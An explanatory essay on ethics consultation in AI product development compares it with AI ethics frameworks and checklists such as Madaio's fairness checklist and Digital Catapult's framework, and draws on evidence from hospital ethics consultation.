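# Ethics consultation in AI development: how hands-on advice differs from frameworks and checklists

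## What ethics consultation is, and the tools it accompanies

In ethics consultation for AI development, someone with ethics expertise talks with a product team about its product to inform the team's decisions. A product team is made up of the engineers, designers and managers who build and release a particular AI system. Some advisers come from outside the company for an afternoon. Others, called embedded ethicists, are ethicists or social scientists who take part in a development team's regular work over time.

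Many companies treat ethics consultation as part of "responsible AI", their name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and social effects of their systems. Much of that work produces documents such as statements of principle, frameworks and checklists. Consultation takes more of an expert's time than a document does, because the expert advises on one product at a time, so it matters what consultation adds. Knowing when ethical choices arise in a product's development helps show this.

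### From idea to release

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) divides the development of a machine-learning system into seven stages: business case, design, data gathering, building, testing, deployment and monitoring.

The bank must first decide whether to build the system at all. One requirement that Morley and colleagues draw from ethical principles is that a system have a clear purpose with a clear benefit. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), participants in the discussion may conclude that the best solution involves no technology.

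If the bank goes ahead, someone has to turn "a good borrower" into a quantity a computer can predict, such as the chance that the applicant repays on time or the profit the bank expects from the loan. These targets favour different people. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) links this step, which researchers call problem formulation, to later difficulties in assessing a system's fairness and performance.

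*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines data collection as deciding how to sample, label and link data, or implicitly accepting decisions that other people made earlier. The bank's records show who repaid, but only among the applicants its loan officers accepted. If those officers turned down good applicants from one part of town, the records don't show the mistake.

The next choice is the metric. An algorithm that is 99 per cent accurate still misjudges one applicant in a hundred, as Morley and colleagues point out, and nobody can tell from the overall figure whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough to launch. *AI of the People* recommends settling the metrics and thresholds at the beginning. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to pick one that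 the model already meets.

After release, the bank still has to decide what to monitor and what would make it withdraw the software. If the system looks up outside information as it runs, as many current AI products do, the bank also has to decide which sources the system may use.

People who don't write the code often make the early choices. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) says that problem formulation may involve executives, product managers, lawyers and marketing staff, and warns that decisions at this stage affect the ethics of every later one. An adviser who meets the engineers during testing may therefore be discussing decisions that somebody else made months before.

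### Principles, tools and conversations

Guidance for these choices comes in three layers. Principles are the most general, and there is a good deal of agreement on them. In May 2019 the 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and six others adopted a common set for AI. Morley and colleagues counted more than 70 such documents from the preceding three years and grouped their recurring themes under five headings: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (whether people can understand and question a system's decisions).

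The principle of justice requires the bank to treat applicants fairly, but it doesn't specify whether fairness means refusing men and women at the same rate or making mistakes about them at the same rate, and a system can satisfy one condition while failing the other. The distance between agreed principles and what developers do is called the principles-to-practice gap. In a survey that Morley and colleagues cite, 79 per cent of tech workers wanted practical resources to help them with ethical questions.

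Translational tools are meant to supply those resources. They are checklists, question sets, software toolkits or documentation templates that turn ethical principles into steps developers can take. One example is the data nutrition label, a summary of a dataset's contents modeled on a food label. At the bank, such a label could show that the loan records leave out everyone the bank refused. The *Playbook* is also a translational tool, with guidance for each development stage.

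The third layer is consultation. An adviser at the bank might ask who the missing applicants are, then whether the bank could make small loans to some of them to find out if they repay, then what result would persuade the team to delay the launch. Each question depends on the answer to the one before. A checklist can contain any of these questions, but its author had to think of them without meeting the team.

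Morley and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this difference matters. They borrow from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that people arrive at sound norms by giving one another reasons and revising their positions. They suggest that tools can take the place of spoken discussion in software development, as when a data label prompts a team to reconsider a dataset. On this view, a good enough tool would leave little for an adviser to do. But a label prompts discussion only if someone on the team responds to it, and tools used without an adviser have a mixed record of getting that response.

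Ethics consultation also has weaknesses. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Bleher and Braun, 2023) compares tools that bring principles into a design with embedded ethicists, who bring their own professional judgement to a team. That judgement adapts to the case, but it can also differ between similar cases, whereas a checklist gives everyone the same questions. An ethicist's judgement can also drift towards the team's outlook or have no influence. There is no settled way to tell whether an embedded ethicist has done a good job.

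Companies can use ethics consultation as easily as written principles for ethics washing, which means using ethical language or activities to look responsible without changing what they do. For example, a company can advertise that it has an ethicist.

### The older practice: ethics consultation in hospitals

Most of the data on ethics consultation comes from medicine. Faihs (2025), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, traces the practice to the United States in the 1970s, when organ transplants, intensive care and life support confronted doctors with decisions that medical knowledge alone could not settle. About 1 per cent of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983 (*Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States*, *AMA Journal of Ethics* issue, 2016), and 93 per cent had one by 1999 (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021, *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*). Accreditation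 contributed to this growth, as the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them since 1992 to have some mechanism for ethical questions.

In a typical case, the patient can no longer speak, nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, and the family and the doctors disagree about continuing treatment, so somebody calls the hospital's ethics service. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a random sample of 600 general hospitals, 77 per cent of which responded in 2017 and 2018. In every hospital with an active service, anyone involved in the case could ask for a consultation, and hardly any services needed the permission of the doctor in charge.

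Most hospital ethics consultants are the hospital's own staff. Doctors made up 24 per cent of consultants and nurses 23 per cent, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators. Philosophers and professional ethicists together made up less than 5 per cent, and only 8 per cent of consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

A small team usually handled ethics consultations in 65 per cent of hospitals, a single consultant in 19 per cent and a full committee in 16 per cent. Large hospitals relied most on individual consultants, and they also had more cases. Hospitals with 500 or more beds had a median of 32 cases a year, while those with fewer than 100 beds had one. Kusterbeck's *How Does Your Ethics Program Compare?* reports a similar pattern in 2023 data, with over 90 per cent of academic medical centres using a single consultant and 73 per cent of community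 hospitals using a team.

Ethics consultation services are common in hospitals but seldom used. Fox and colleagues found a service in 86 per cent of US general hospitals, and 74 per cent had one that had handled a case in the past year. They estimate 68,000 case consultations a year nationally, but the median service handled three. The 2023 data cover 15,725 consultations at 465 hospitals, but the hospitals volunteered and each applied its own definition, so an informal phone call counts as a consultation at one hospital and not at another. In Germany, 91 per cent of the heads of children's departments who answered a survey reported a service, and about half of those with one used it only every four to six months, according to *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*.

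An ethics consultant's advice is not binding. The American Medical Association (AMA), the professional body for US doctors, says in its opinion *Ethics Consultations* (2022) that nobody should have to accept a consultant's recommendation, but that doctors who decline it should explain their reasoning.

Consultants also disagree about how much advice to give. *Who am I to Say?* (2026) argues that they have become mediators who withhold their own moral judgement, and that they should train to give more directive advice. The survey by Fox and colleagues doesn't quite fit this account, since services recommended a single best course of action in 46 per cent of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50 per cent and made no recommendation in 4 per cent. But the services were reporting on themselves, and a "best course" may sometimes be whatever the family and the doctors had already agreed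 on.

Consultants have no formal power, so they depend on their standing with colleagues. Some receive hundreds of requests a year and others very few, a difference that Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* attributes partly to relationships with medical staff. The corresponding idea in AI development is epistemic trust, the degree to which practitioners find an ethics intervention, its content and the people running it credible enough to engage with.

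An important difference between hospitals and AI companies is who can ask for ethics advice. A patient's family can call the ethics service, but the people whom a bank's software will refuse have no such option and usually do not know that anyone is building it. An adviser to a product team therefore has to raise the interests of these absent people with employees of the company selling the product.

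### Advising, reviewing and training

Advising helps a team make its own decision. Reviewing means judging a project, and if the review has authority, the project must pass it before going ahead. Training teaches people to recognise and reason through ethical questions in general, whether or not they are working on a product.

One ethics programme may do several jobs, as many do in hospitals. The AMA's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022) describes committees that advise on cases, teach staff and help to write policy. Danis and colleagues found that 77 per cent of hospital ethics programmes were responsible for teaching all staff and that three quarters led the periodic review of existing policies. Research on human subjects, however, needs the approval of a separate institutional review board, and only 13 per cent of ethics programmes included research ethics in their work.

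One argument for keeping the adviser and the judge apart is that people speak more freely to someone who cannot stop their project. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) reports interviews with experts on assistive technology, for example for people with dementia. One technology researcher wanted ethicists to contribute constructively during a project rather than grade their partners' work afterwards. This is a single interviewee's opinion, but it points to a real drawback of combining the two jobs. However, an adviser who can only recommend changes has little recourse when a team stops listening.

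### Comparing one arrangement with another

Ethics consultation arrangements differ in who pays the adviser, when the adviser arrives and how long they stay, whether the advice is binding, what the parties write down, and what evidence exists of the advice's effect. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics work inside companies, covered similar questions about where ethics staff sat in the organisation, when they met product teams, and whether those teams had to involve them.

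How ethics advisers are paid affects their independence. In 71 per cent of US hospitals, nobody is paid specifically for ethics work, according to the more reliable of two estimates from Danis and colleagues, so the adviser is typically a colleague giving up time. This gives the adviser little financial reason to please anyone, but it also leaves the service short of staff. The most common complaint was a lack of time, money and people. In an AI company, the adviser's salary or fee often comes from the firm whose product is under discussion. The technology researcher in *AI-Assisted Ethics?* thought that ethicists should not belong to the same institute as the developers, so that they keep a professional distance.

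Ethics consultants who wait for a request hear only about problems that somebody has already noticed. In half of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, the ethics programme's greatest difficulty was that staff did not use it. Some hospitals therefore send consultants out to look for conflicts, and *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* examines compulsory consultation. For an AI product, it matters whether the adviser arrived before or after the team settled the product's purpose, data and metric.

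The length of consultations varies even more. At the University of California, Irvine, the ethics team usually discusses its recommendations with the treating doctors within 24 hours, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*. Digital Catapult, a British technology centre, gave start-ups similarly brief consultations. An embedded ethicist may stay for the whole project. Short consultations cost less, but the product keeps changing after the adviser leaves.

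The AMA's rule shows that advice can fall between a veto and a suggestion, with a team free to refuse it as long as the team gives its reasons. This works best when somebody keeps a record, and hospitals have improved at this. Consultants entered 81 per cent of cases in the patient's medical record, and more than half in detail, compared with 29 per cent in detail in 2000. A company has a motive not to keep such records, since a written warning that it ignored may be used in court later.

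There is little good evidence that ethics consultation works, even in medicine. Only 19 per cent of US hospitals formally evaluated their service, down from 28 per cent in 2000. *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, a systematic review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, found only four randomised trials, with 1,165 intensive-care patients in total, and rated the certainty of the results as very low. One trial of consultation on request, with 62 patients, found more agreement about care. In another, where consultants came unasked, 86 per cent of staff were satisfied with care, compared with 81 per cent without consultants. Among patients and their representatives, the figures were 75 per cent with consultants and 84 per cent without. Neither difference in satisfaction was statistically significant.

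Evidence about AI products can be ranked in a similar way. A team's statement that a session was useful is weak evidence, because people tend to be polite about help they receive. A documented change to the product is stronger evidence, and it would be stronger still if a similar team using only a checklist had failed to make the same change.

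## Frameworks and checklists used without an adviser

To judge what an adviser adds, it helps to know first how far a team gets with a tool but without one. A fairness checklist from Microsoft Research is a good case because the researchers wrote it with the kind of people who would use it and later studied how such people would adapt it to their own products.

### A fairness checklist written with its users

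Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, started from the poor record of checklists that outsiders impose. In aviation, manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed to duplicate other checks, and misuse of checklists led to several well-known crashes in the 1980s. In medicine, surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

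The researchers recruited 48 people from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The others included designers, software engineers and consultants. The researchers held 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, asking how people handled fairness problems and what they wanted from a checklist.

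Researchers drafted a checklist from existing ones and earlier research. In two rounds of 90-minute workshops, 38 people worked through it, putting sticky notes beside items they would change and coloured dots on items their team would find easy or hard. In the second round, participants also commented on storyboards of a company introducing the checklist well or badly, and drew their own.

Many participants said that their teams dealt with fairness by chance. Occasionally an engineer noticed something that looked unfair, talked to whoever sat nearby and found a fix. Much therefore depended on who noticed a problem and how hard that person was willing to push. One participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that pushing would hurt their careers. Another said that competitors released something new every week and that the job was to go fast.

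Participants hoped that a checklist would make fairness part of the official process. One pointed out that busy teams drop unofficial work first. They also hoped it would protect people who raise concerns, since doing so would simply be the next item on the list. One participant wanted everybody to have a "big red button" that they could press without getting a reputation as a troublemaker.

Checklists have sometimes made it easier for people to raise concerns and be heard. A participant in a study by Madaio and colleagues recalled that after a checklist for accessibility (making software usable by disabled people) was introduced, one person's request for a review was enough to make teams hold back products they would previously have released. The study also cites research in which, after surgical checklists were introduced, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were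 more likely to listen. Having an adviser doesn't automatically have this effect, because a team may like its adviser and still have no point in its schedule at which somebody has to listen.

The final version, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, has six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch. One of the first items is whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI. A later one is who will gain power from the system and who will lose it. Under the checklist, a team that can't fix a harm it finds should write down why and "consider aborting development".

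The researchers deliberately left pass marks out of the checklist. Participants had feared that teams would "game" any numerical target, and one said that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing. Another remembered people ticking every box on security checklists and wrongly concluding that their software was safe. So the items use words like "scrutinize", and each team defines its own criteria for fairness.

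Using the checklist without an adviser leaves a lot of responsibility with the team. Its preamble advises people who don't feel able to detect or reduce harms to seek help, but gives no guidance on whom to ask. Participants expected particular trouble with getting the views of the people a system affects, because teams lacked the money and the methods. They also expected trouble with monitoring fairness after launch, because teams already tracked speed and revenue but had no process for tracking fairness. They thought the checklist would need support from senior managers, as well as a product manager to adapt it.

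The study is good evidence of what practitioners want from a checklist but weak evidence of what they would do with one, because these are all predictions. The researchers did not watch anyone use the finished checklist on a product, and people who answer an advertisement for a study of fairness probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

### Adapting the checklist to a product

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. Three of the practitioners had already used the checklist. Each participant described a recent project, then edited the checklist to suit it while thinking aloud.

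Employers did not recognise editing the checklist as work, though it was a job in itself. Someone has to decide which items apply, turn each into a task, assign it to a person and set a date. One participant loved the item about power but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

One data science manager went through an ethics checklist with the whole team at the start of each project. When somebody later asked why a health model included race, the manager could point back to that conversation, in which the team had agreed that it couldn't measure unequal effects without recording race. The checklist prompted the kind of discussion its makers hope for, but the manager had to call the meeting.

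Once a team had adapted the checklist, nobody clearly owned it. Participants didn't know who should judge whether an item was complete, or who could stop a project that did badly. Several wondered about having an approver, but most thought their organisation had nobody with the expertise. One product manager wanted a trained responsible AI adviser on the team to read the completed checklist, point out what the team had missed and perhaps say the project shouldn't go ahead.

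That request combines ethics consultation with review that carries authority. The data science manager saw a danger in the authority, because people will "just do it as busywork" if a compliance officer makes every project complete an ethics checklist. The manager thought the tool was useful for people who discuss ethics in good faith, but had no idea how to make a company do so. With only 13 interviews, the study can't show how common these problems are.

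### Too flexible or too strict

In *From What to How*, the 2019 paper used in the previous section, Morley and colleagues looked for existing tools and narrowed more than 1,000 search results to 425 relevant sources. They sorted the tools into a grid of their five principles by their seven stages.

Morley and colleagues sorted AI ethics tools by ethical principle and stage of development, and found them unevenly spread. The largest group addressed explicability at the testing stage, where developers could choose among many statistical methods for explaining a model's output. Tools for beneficence were mostly for the planning stages, and almost no tools covered deployment. Morley and colleagues suggest that explanation attracted researchers because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They also found that most tools came with little help on how to use them.

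Two years later, in *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) concluded more harshly from the same work that almost all of these tools are either too flexible or too strict. A tool is too flexible if nearly any behaviour can satisfy it, which makes ethics washing easy. For example, a bank can tick the checklist item "Have you considered fairness?" after a minute's thought.

A tool is too strict if it applies one answer everywhere. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the four-fifths rule as an example of very concrete guidance. Under this rule, which comes from US employment regulation, it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. A bank could satisfy the rule by lending to people who can't repay, leaving them worse off than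 a refusal would.

A framework that leaves more room for judgement also leaves more room for excuses, while one with fixed thresholds ignores circumstances. Morley and colleagues think that a middle level exists, but that finding it takes judgement in each case. They support this with three limits of existing tools. They also concede that other kinds of help can overcome some of these limits, and mention Digital Catapult, which offers consultations along with its framework of questions. Each limit therefore raises the question of whether a better tool would remove it without an adviser.

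### Tools set standards that nobody has tested

Hardly anyone has evaluated the ethics tools that developers use to assess their systems. Morley and colleagues worry that this lack of evaluation lets a company choose whichever tool defines an ethical principle in the way that suits the company best.

The 2019 paper gives the example of a mortgage lender whose system turns a woman down because of her sex. The lender uses a tool that produces counterfactual explanations, which are statements of what would have changed the outcome. The tool may offer several that could all be true, such as a higher income, more collateral or a smaller loan. If the lender passes one of these on and never mentions the applicant's sex, it has still met the tool's standard for explaining a decision.

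Better tools could remove much of this problem, because tools can be tested. Researchers could build a lending model that they know discriminates, give the tool to some teams and not to others, and count how many teams in each group notice. Such tests are rare. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 responsible AI tools and found any sign of validation for only 82, even counting hypothetical case studies and tests of whether the code ran. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most reported small laboratory studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, and few examined whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

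A tool can be easy to use and have no effect. Berman and colleagues give the example of a template for documenting datasets. If the template is meant to reduce misuse of data, showing that it works requires evidence that misuse fell because of it. Education has more experience with such evaluation, and the US Department of Education runs a "What Works Clearinghouse" that assesses the evidence for teaching methods. Teams have used toolkits more widely since 2023, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), but wider use does not show that the toolkits help.

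Even if several tools had been tested, a lender could still pick the one that made it look best, so someone other than the lender has to choose. This limit does not favour ethics consultation, since nobody has tested most advisers either, and even in hospitals the trials of ethics consultation are few and weak.

### Tools find problems without solving them

Morley and colleagues call many tools "diagnostic" but not "prescriptive". They give the example of a tool that can show a dataset is biased but gives developers little help in correcting it.

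Some tools do offer remedies. IBM's AI Fairness 360, which Kuehnert and colleagues list, includes methods for reducing bias in data and in training. At the bank from the previous section, software of this kind could give more weight to the few accepted applicants from the part of town that the loan officers misjudged. But it can't fill in the missing records. To get those, the bank would need to make trial loans to people it would normally refuse, and decide how much money to risk on them. Morley and colleagues have such cases in mind when they criticize technical fixes for harms with social causes.

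A tool written for banks could include a specific remedy, such as lending to a random sample of rejected applicants, and that instruction would be precise and quite useful. The equivalent instruction for a system that allocates liver transplants would be appalling. A tool can therefore prescribe more if it covers fewer kinds of product, but somebody would have to write one for each kind and keep it up to date. I don't think this is hopeless, but it is a lot of work, and new products will keep appearing that no tool covers. An adviser has an advantage here because they can hear the details before suggesting a remedy.

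Morley and colleagues add that identifying a problem doesn't settle who has to act on it. The 2024 interviews support this point, since participants could imagine completing an item on unequal performance and then not knowing who could halt the launch. An adviser who can only recommend changes doesn't solve this problem, so the company has to give somebody the authority to decide.

### Teams treat tools as one-off tests

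Morley and colleagues say that practitioners too often complete a tool for compliance and forget about it. Ethical considerations included in the business case can then be missing from the code when the system goes live. For example, the bank's team might promise not to use an applicant's address. Months later an engineer finds that adding postcodes improves accuracy, and nobody looks at the form again. Morley and colleagues think this can be worse than having no tool, because people stop worrying.

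One proposal is for a team to examine a system in at least three phases. Early on, the team would consider whether it is developing the right system. During development, it would check whether it is building the system the right way, and after release, whether the system still works as it should.

The fairness checklist has items for every stage of development, including watching for unexpected groups of users, planning how to shut the system down and regularly revisiting earlier items. Kuehnert and colleagues found only two validated tools that covered every stage, this checklist and an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office. Only 27 per cent of the validated tools dealt with monitoring.

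Yet participants in the 2020 study expected to struggle with the monitoring items, among others. A checklist can include a task for next March, but somebody has to open it then. Teams could put the items into the software they use to plan and release their work, as several participants in the 2024 study wanted. Madaio and colleagues warn that such software suits tasks that people finish once, whereas fairness work needs repeating. An automatic check would avoid that problem. For instance, a bank could block any new version of its model that widens the gap in error rates between groups. Such checks would work for harms that the team has already thought of and can measure.

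This limit has more to do with how companies use tools than with how people write them, and it applies equally to an adviser who comes for an afternoon. An embedded ethicist is better placed, because they attend the team's meetings and may hear about the postcodes.

### A tool for autonomous driving

In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) believe that better tools can still succeed. They say AI ethics first produced principles and then tools, and that neither had much effect on practitioners because both were abstract and came from outside the practitioners' field. The third moment would consist of tools written in the language of a particular industry.

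The researchers began with the 2019 typology, removed tools that were no longer available and added newer resources, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. They published the collection on GitBook, a website for technical documentation, so that it would look familiar to programmers. It has a section for each stage of development and another on ethics and virtues. A search function answers questions in ordinary language, and an open licence lets any company make its own version. The researchers also wrote a section for autonomous vehicles.

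A survey emailed to 40 autonomous driving companies in January 2024 got nine responses, seven of them complete. The respondents found the tool relatable and its layout adequate, but said the language was still too general and wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples.

Hladikova and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as validating their approach. Nine people who chose to answer an email gave their opinion of a website, and the survey didn't cover whether anyone had used the tool on a vehicle or changed anything as a result. The written comments are more informative than the ratings, because in them respondents repeated the complaint about tools that don't prescribe what to do, even though this tool had a section for their own industry. A second version with worked examples might satisfy them, but they may have wanted advice about the specific car they were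 working on.

### Whether translating principles is the right aim

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what a principle means while they make technical choices, such as what data to collect and which proxies to use. On this view, there is no finished principle for a tool to translate, whereas everything so far assumes that people have principles and need help putting them into practice.

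Researchers interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026, all involved with AI systems designed to combat human trafficking. They chose this field because nearly everyone in it shares a moral purpose, so a lack of good intentions is unlikely to explain why people's practices differ.

Practices differed a great deal, even between two interviewees who could both truthfully tick a checklist box marked "privacy". One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no accounts, included a quick-exit button, and reset after two hours of inactivity. The other interviewee gathered intelligence on traffickers, thought of privacy mainly as a duty to keep the collected data safe, and was willing to use any data that might expose exploitation.

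Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

- **Nobody perceives it.** An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records had nothing to add when the interviewer raised racial profiling.
- **Something else outweighs it.** An interviewee who worked on supply-chain software said that revenue had to come first.
- **People can't act on it.** A researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, but had neither the money nor the contacts.
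- **It doesn't last in the product.** Some tools lapsed after staff left, and one interviewee's more protective way of classifying vulnerable people found few users.

One paper concludes that a checklist alone may be too rigid for ethics work in AI development. It adds that a review of a finished system will miss what the team decided against. For instance, one team chose not to collect photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. The finished tool would not show that decision.

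This interview study relies on what people said about their own work, and the researchers spoke to no survivors of trafficking. They also didn't watch anyone use a checklist, so the remark about rigidity is an inference. It seems reasonable for checklists that compare a finished product with fixed principles, but less so for the fairness checklist, which has a team define its own criteria and start before anything is built. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves recommend that teams record their assumptions, their trade-offs and the alternatives they rejected, and a template would be a sensible way to do that.

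Their strongest point against tools is that people can fail to notice ethical problems. The investigator who had nothing to say about profiling would presumably have left that line of a form blank too. A longer list of possible harms might have helped a little, and a person able to pursue the question would probably have helped more. That person needn't be an ethicist, since another interviewee said that meeting real users could quickly change a project's direction. But neither a checklist nor an adviser would have been much help to the researcher on forced labour, who already knew what the project needed and couldn't pay for it.

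## Digital Catapult: short consultations with start-ups

In 2018, Digital Catapult, a UK innovation centre that helps companies adopt new digital technology, began offering start-ups a list of ethical questions and people to discuss them with. The start-ups belonged to Machine Intelligence Garage, a free programme the centre had opened in 2017 because young AI companies could not afford enough computing power. The programme gave them computing time, technical help and introductions to investors.

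Digital Catapult (2018) announced an independent Ethics Committee for the programme that July. Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who later co-wrote *From What to How*, chaired it. A steering group of senior figures would oversee principles and tools, and a working group of six would meet the start-ups. The six included a product manager for health data, a professor of computational legal theory and a researcher on catastrophic risks. Only one had "ethics" in their job title. Most hospital ethics consultants also come from other professions.

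The committee released its framework in September and invited AI companies to test it, according to *Contributing to Digital Catapult AI Ethics Framework* (2018), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where one of the six worked. In Computer Weekly's *Digital Catapult launches Ethics Framework for AI and machine learning*, Jeremy Silver, Digital Catapult's chief executive, said the framework contained no enforceable rules because, at such an early stage, they might put companies off working out what responsible AI meant in practice.

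### Four levels and seven concepts

Morley and colleagues describe the framework's levels in *Ethics as a Service*, each more concrete than the one above. The top level contains the five principles from the 2019 typology, such as beneficence and justice. The next level has seven concepts that interpret the principles for a business. Each concept has a list of questions, and the lowest level links to practical tools, such as software for finding bias in data.

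A later edition, Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework*, has 79 questions. The table gives an example for each concept, shortened.

| Principle | Concept | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Be clear about the benefits | 10 | Who or what might benefit? |
| Beneficence | Consider the business model | 8 | What happens to the data if another company buys yours? |
| Non-maleficence | Know and manage the risks | 11 | Are there customers you would turn away? |
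| Non-maleficence | Use data responsibly | 18 | Can people remove themselves from the dataset, and from models trained on it? |
| Autonomy | Be open and understandable in communications | 7 | Do you speak honestly about the product's risks? |
| Justice | Promote diversity, equality and inclusion | 8 | Could the product harm the rights of some group? |
| Explicability | Be worthy of trust | 17 | Who is accountable if things go wrong, and do they have the skills? |

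Digital Catapult wrote its framework as questions to avoid assuming that one answer is correct for everybody. It advised companies to start on the questions as early as possible and return to them at each milestone, and it warned that many of the questions would have no immediate answer. The framework assumes that companies comply with the law and covers what they might do beyond that.

Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, object that the framework doesn't make clear how its makers chose its values, and that it relies on developers who already know about the risks. The first objection is only partly fair, because Morley and colleagues explain that the seven concepts came from analysing documents and consulting practitioners and people affected by AI. The second is harder to answer, because a team that has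 never thought about a risk can answer all 79 questions without recognising it.

The list would be too flexible by Morley and colleagues' own standard if a company used it alone, so whether the framework does any good depends a lot on the conversation that goes with it.

### The conversation

According to Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020), every start-up from the programme's sixth cohort (2018) onwards had a consultation when it joined. Two members of the working group, by then renamed the Advisory Group, led a discussion based on the framework. The companies knew the questions, so they knew roughly what the discussion would cover.

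Digital Catapult told the start-ups that the advisers were not there to judge them or remove them from the programme. It wanted each consultation to be a practical conversation about the company's product that would start some tangible change in the business. Consultations typically ended with specific steps for the company to take. Digital Catapult kept a record of each one, removed the names and grouped the issues by theme. By April 2020, more than 35 start-ups had taken part.

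Some of the advice was simple. Several founders didn't want to sell to particular industries, and the advisers suggested that they say so on their websites and make it company policy. The advisers also asked what would happen to a start-up's data and tools if a company with different values bought it. The framework includes that question, but it is directly relevant to a founder who has just promised never to sell to a certain industry, because a new owner may not keep the promise.

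Another start-up had an app that an app store had approved for teenagers. The approval had prompted the company to make sure it wasn't promoting drinking, smoking, gambling or sexualised images. Digital Catapult called this an essential first step, and the consultations then turned to whether it is legitimate to promote products to teenagers at all, even ones that seem harmless.

The advisers had some independence from the companies, because the start-ups paid nothing and an adviser lost no fee by annoying them. But Digital Catapult wanted its start-ups to grow, and it measured the programme largely by the money they raised and the jobs they created.

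### A worker who is asked for consent

The consultations also covered AI that managers use to monitor staff. Some start-ups had already built in safeguards. At one manufacturing site, the software notified employees and asked for their consent when a manager added them to an application.

This product would probably have passed a checklist. One of the framework's questions is whether the company obtained consent for its data, and this company could truthfully have answered yes. It could also have described the notice and the consent request, which is more than many employers offer.

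Digital Catapult objected that the safeguard assumes workers are free to refuse. Some may not feel comfortable saying no to a manager, and others may believe that refusing will count against them. If they consent because they feel they have no choice, the manager gains a means of surveillance that looks voluntary.

The discussion in this case went further than the framework, since none of the 79 questions in the later edition is about whether a person would lose anything by refusing. The closest questions are about whether people can remove themselves from a dataset and how far they control the use of their data. The framework places autonomy, the principle most obviously at stake here, under communications, so its autonomy questions are about how openly a company talks about its risks and policies.

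From there an adviser could ask who sees the refusals. If the manager who added a worker also learns that the worker declined, most workers will press yes. The company might then hide individual refusals from managers, or redesign the product so it doesn't identify anyone. If neither is possible, it could at least stop describing the arrangement as consent.

A better checklist could have caught part of the problem. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that also applied in Britain, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, so a lawyer could have written an item asking whether people can refuse without penalty. A company might still have ticked that item because it offered a "no" button, whereas an adviser can ask what happens after somebody presses it.

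However, only the workers really know how free they feel, and a conversation between two advisers and a start-up doesn't include them. Digital Catapult's account of the example ends with the objection, so it is also unclear whether this company changed anything.

### Companies that pointed to the law

Many start-ups treated responsible data use as a legal matter. Some told the advisers that they could skip that part of the framework because they collected no personal data. Others answered that they complied with GDPR. The advisers had to keep explaining that the questions still applied.

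Suppose a start-up predicts faults in factory machines from vibration readings. It holds no personal data, so GDPR barely applies. But if all the readings come from new machines, the software may miss faults in old ones, putting the people who work beside them at risk. The framework includes a question about whether the training data suits the intended use, but a founder who decides that the data section is about privacy will miss it.

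This is probably the clearest advantage of the consultations over the framework alone. The framework's questions were good enough, but companies had a plausible reason for not answering them, and someone had to tell them it was wrong. The later edition tries to do this in its data section, which opens by calling compliance with laws such as GDPR a good starting point and then lists what compliance leaves out. Digital Catapult regularly revised the framework after consultations, so these conversations may have led to that wording. If so, companies that never meet an adviser can now read part of what the advisers contributed.

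The start-ups made a similar mistake about fairness, often using the word to mean unbiased data. The advisers wanted them to choose between concepts of fairness, a choice that cleaning a dataset doesn't settle.

### Why the advisers did not pass judgement

Digital Catapult considered having the advisers rule on whether each company was ethical, but was glad that it hadn't. It thought this was usually not a yes-or-no question, and that advisers who don't have to give a verdict can have more open conversations, which are more likely to lead to change.

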